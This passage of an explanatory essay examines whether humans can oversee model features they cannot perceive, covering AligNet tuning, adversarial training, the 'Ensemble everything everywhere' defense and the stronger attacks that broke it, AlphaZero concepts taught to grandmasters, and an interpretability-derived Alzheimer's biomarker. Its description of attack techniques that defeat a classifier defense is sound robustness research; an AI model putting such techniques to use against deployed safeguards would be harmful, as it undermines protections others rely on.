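The students can score higher than people because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and one person often disagrees with the majority. The tuned models were also more uncertain about the comparisons that took people longer. For very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before tuning and about 0.5 afterward.

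Tuning also made the models better at classifying images. When they were given one labeled example of each category and tested on ten image datasets, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. On a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One likely reason is that tuning made broad categories matter more in the models' representations. One untuned model represented lizards similarly to plants and fruits with similar colors or textures. After tuning, it represented them more like other animals.

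However, these results do not show that the students stopped using features people can't see. The difficult photographs were unaltered, so they did not test resistance to adversarial examples. The training rewards only the right pattern of similarities, regardless of how the student produces it. A student that recognized frogs partly from an invisible pattern could still place them next to other animals. The teacher is even less likely to have lost such features, because its adapter only rescales and mixes the numbers in a representation. The original information is still there unless the adapter completely cancels some combination of those numbers.

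Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, since human judgments contain mistakes and vary between individuals and cultures. Tuning a model to match people could also discard information from medical images. For example, an untrained doctor's sense of which retinas look alike contains almost no information about the patients' sex.

### Training against attacks

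Adversarial training aims more directly at non-robust features. The developer keeps altering the training pictures to fool the current model, and looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[ max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer, *y* is the correct label, and the maximum is over all changes δ within a chosen limit. If each attack takes ten rounds, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

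Whether this makes a model ignore a hidden feature depends on how much an attacker can change each color value. In the earlier made-up pictures, a faint pattern shifts every value by 0.01 amid much larger random variation, and a classifier that uses the pattern is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.005 lowers its accuracy to 92%, and one who can change each value by 0.01 lowers it to 50%. Researchers commonly allow changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031. At that limit, using the pattern does more harm than good, so training strongly pushes the model to ignore it.

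Suppose instead that the pattern shifts only 100 scattered values, by 0.05 each. People would probably still not notice it among so much random variation. A classifier that uses it is right 99.4% of the time without an attack and 82% under an attack of 0.031, so adversarial training could leave the pattern in use. Adversarial training discourages features that a permitted attack can reverse, and these only partly overlap with the features people can't perceive.

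A model can still represent a feature that its output ignores, because training penalizes wrong answers and a layer can carry information that later layers don't use. Experiments with model metamers suggest that much of the mismatch remains even after adversarial training. *MAME*, which explores metamers with feedback from human viewers, found that people and models agreed fairly well on higher-level image features but differed in low-level processing.

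Removing non-robust features can make a model much less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary pictures and another on versions from which they had tried to remove these features. The second was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary test pictures. This comparison may overstate the practical loss, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and a non-robust feature that helps there may cause errors elsewhere. Even so, removing real signal will usually lower accuracy on the task where the signal was useful.

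### Many resolutions at once

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make image classifiers robust without adversarial training. They based their approach on human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see most of a scene blurred. A person therefore recognizes a cat from a stream of slightly different images, while a classifier normally gets one sharp image.

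The method shrinks each 32-by-32-pixel picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies to the original size, and stacks all four versions. It shifts each version slightly and adds noise and small changes in contrast and color. The classifier labels the whole stack at once, so an attacker has to find a change that works at several resolutions.

The method also uses the classifier's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, earlier layers still represent the image mostly as a dog. So they had several layers score every label and combined the scores with a rule inspired by a type of auction. The rule adjusts the scores so that an extreme score from one layer can't decide the result. It then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each label, so an attack has to fool more than two layers.

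On a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, the method correctly classified about 72% of pictures from CIFAR-10 and 48% from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. These results were close to or better than the best at the time. When the researchers altered a picture to raise the score for a label, the changes also began to look like the labeled object instead of noise. They proposed that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. If that were true, an overseer could check a model for features people can't perceive by looking at a few attacks.

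*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later contradicted it, finding that the method mostly made adversarial examples harder to find rather than rarer. The random noise and the rule for combining layers made it hard to calculate which small changes would fool the classifier, so the standard attacks often stopped too early.

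To check this, the team rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It passed this test only 60% of the time. They next designed a stronger attack. They replaced the combining rule with a simple average, found alterations that fooled this simplified copy, and tried them on the real classifier. They also averaged each calculation over many random versions of the picture. The table gives the share of 100 test pictures that the classifier still got right:

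| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Alterations found on the simplified copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random versions | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more rounds and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack lowered the figures to about 11% and 14%. These are corrected results, because Fort himself found a programming error in the first version of the evaluation that had allowed changes up to ten times too large. The evaluation covers only the classifiers that the public code produces. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best results came from larger models and longer training runs, which they did not release.

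Some of the successful alterations looked meaningful, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog. Others looked like noise even when Zhang and colleagues magnified them. Attacks on robust models often look meaningful, but so can attacks on models that aren't robust, and an earlier defense called ME-Net had failed in the same way. So an overseer can't conclude from a few meaningful-looking attacks that a model has no imperceptible features. The result also weakens the convergent abstraction essay's main example of a design change that brings a model's concepts closer to human ones.

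Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from adversarial training, defenses of this kind have all failed under stronger attacks. Two different kinds of defense have held up. One proves that no change to the picture within a set limit can alter the model's answer, and the other averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the picture, often about a thousand. In 2026, Fort and two other researchers still treated adversarial examples as an unsolved problem.

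### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nonetheless found that many human chess concepts could be read from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans lack and tried to teach them to four current or former world champions.

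This tests only the concept gap. The players can see every piece, so their eyesight doesn't explain anything they miss.

The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They then searched for a vector *v* in the network's activity such that

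*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at each move *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ is the activity in the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the activity in an inferior one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that fit, they chose one with as few large entries as possible, to leave out anything irrelevant. No one had to name a concept or supply labeled examples.

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represented. The team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns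 from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Together, the filters would keep about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would press on. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep the advantage. The researchers could describe the concept only roughly, as piece maneuvers that span the board.

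Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the puzzles had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
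| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The study's weakness is that it describes no control group. Players who had spent the same time on other AlphaZero positions might have improved just as much by learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think top players are less susceptible to it because they search for unusual ideas anyway. They did run the comparison on programs, which improved far more after training on examples of a concept than on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. Running the same comparison with strong but less famous players would be inexpensive and would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

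Even on the most favorable reading, part of the gap remains, since the champions still missed more than half of the new puzzles. But they had little time with each concept, and some might have done better with more practice or a chance to try moves against the program.

### A clue in blood samples

The grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's. In science, nobody already knows the right answers, so researchers have to turn what they find in a model into something they can measure.

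In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes an attempt to narrow the gap. It studied Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and on the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the loose fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Prima Mente trained the final classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

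Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, one of those chemical marks, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on it. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. But when the team used a sparse autoencoder to trace what drove the diagnosis, nine units accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. An overseer who had used only the probes could easily have concluded that the classifier relied on methylation.

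The team then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. It kept the 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements that were consistently useful in the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on samples from 25 people in a separate study. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on the types of cell the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. A classifier combining all three kinds of measurement reached 0.84 but could not detect Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the signal is not just a general sign of neurodegeneration.

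With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) overlaps with the one for methylation (0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire also says that fragment length might reflect how staff collected the samples rather than the disease. Goodfire's later article, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, calls the result a discovery of "a previously-unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers", which overstates the evidence. The company has a specific and surprising hypothesis that other laboratories can test without using Pleiades.

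This was an evidence gap, and it was easy to close once someone knew what to look for. People can't sense the length of a DNA fragment, but length is an ordinary concept, and laboratories already measure it.

The later article also explains why a concept can look more alien than it is. Sparse autoencoders often break one smooth structure into many pieces. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranged words by how well they rhymed with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. The units that made up this curve had labels such as words beginning with "Hor" or "Port", and even triangles. The list of labels showed no common theme, though it was obvious from the whole curve. Researchers should check whether puzzling units make sense together before concluding that there is a concept gap.

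### What false color can and cannot show

Biologists have long used a simple method to make the ultraviolet markings on flowers visible to people. They photograph the flower with a camera sensitive to ultraviolet light and display that light as a visible color, such as blue. People can then see where the markings are and how strong they are.

The picture doesn't show what a bee or a bird experiences. It also has to leave out some of the color information a bird receives, because a bird has four types of cone and a screen has only three colors. If the screen shows ultraviolet as blue, blue as green and green as red, it has no color left for red light. The hummingbirds in Colorado could tell different mixtures of ultraviolet and red apart, but such a picture would show them all as blue, differing only in brightness. Biologists can make several pictures, each with a different channel missing,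 and compare them.

The fragment-length measurements work like false color, turning a signal that people can't sense into numbers they can plot. People can use those numbers without knowing what the signal is like for Pleiades, if it is like anything. The chess puzzles served a different purpose. The players could already see the board, but they needed enough examples to learn which positions belonged together.

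The magnified attacks on the multi-resolution classifier show a limit of false color. Magnification made every alteration visible, and some then looked like parts of a dog or an apple, but others still looked like noise. Seeing the evidence a model responds to may not tell people why that evidence favors one answer over another.

### Which features each approach can reach

A feature can escape people because their senses don't register it, because it is too faint, because nobody has noticed it, or because it combines too many cues to hold in mind. The approaches reach these cases to different degrees:

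| Why people miss the feature | Changing the model | Extending human perception |
|---|---|---|
| The senses do not register it | Developers can leave the signal out of the data, and lose whatever it predicts | False color or direct measurement, as with DNA fragments |
| The difference is too small | Adversarial training reduces reliance on it, if an allowed attack can reverse it | Magnification makes it visible but not always meaningful |
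| Nobody has noticed it | AligNet can give more weight to what people do notice, but may leave the feature in use | Teaching, as with the retinal cues and perhaps the chess concepts |
| It combines too many cues | No demonstrated solution | Only when a few of the cues do most of the work |

None of these approaches works for a feature that depends on a very large number of weak cues. Suppose 1,001 independent cues each point to the right answer 55% of the time. A model that goes with the majority of them will be right more than 99% of the time. A person who has learned to see every cue but can keep track of only seven at once will be right about 61% of the time, and more teaching won't help. Goodfire's simple classifier avoided this problem by keeping only 11 of 2,478 measurements, which is enough only if the others add little.

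A computer could count all 1,001 cues, and an overseer could check the count. But the overseer would still not know why that combination of cues predicts the answer, or under what conditions it would stop doing so.
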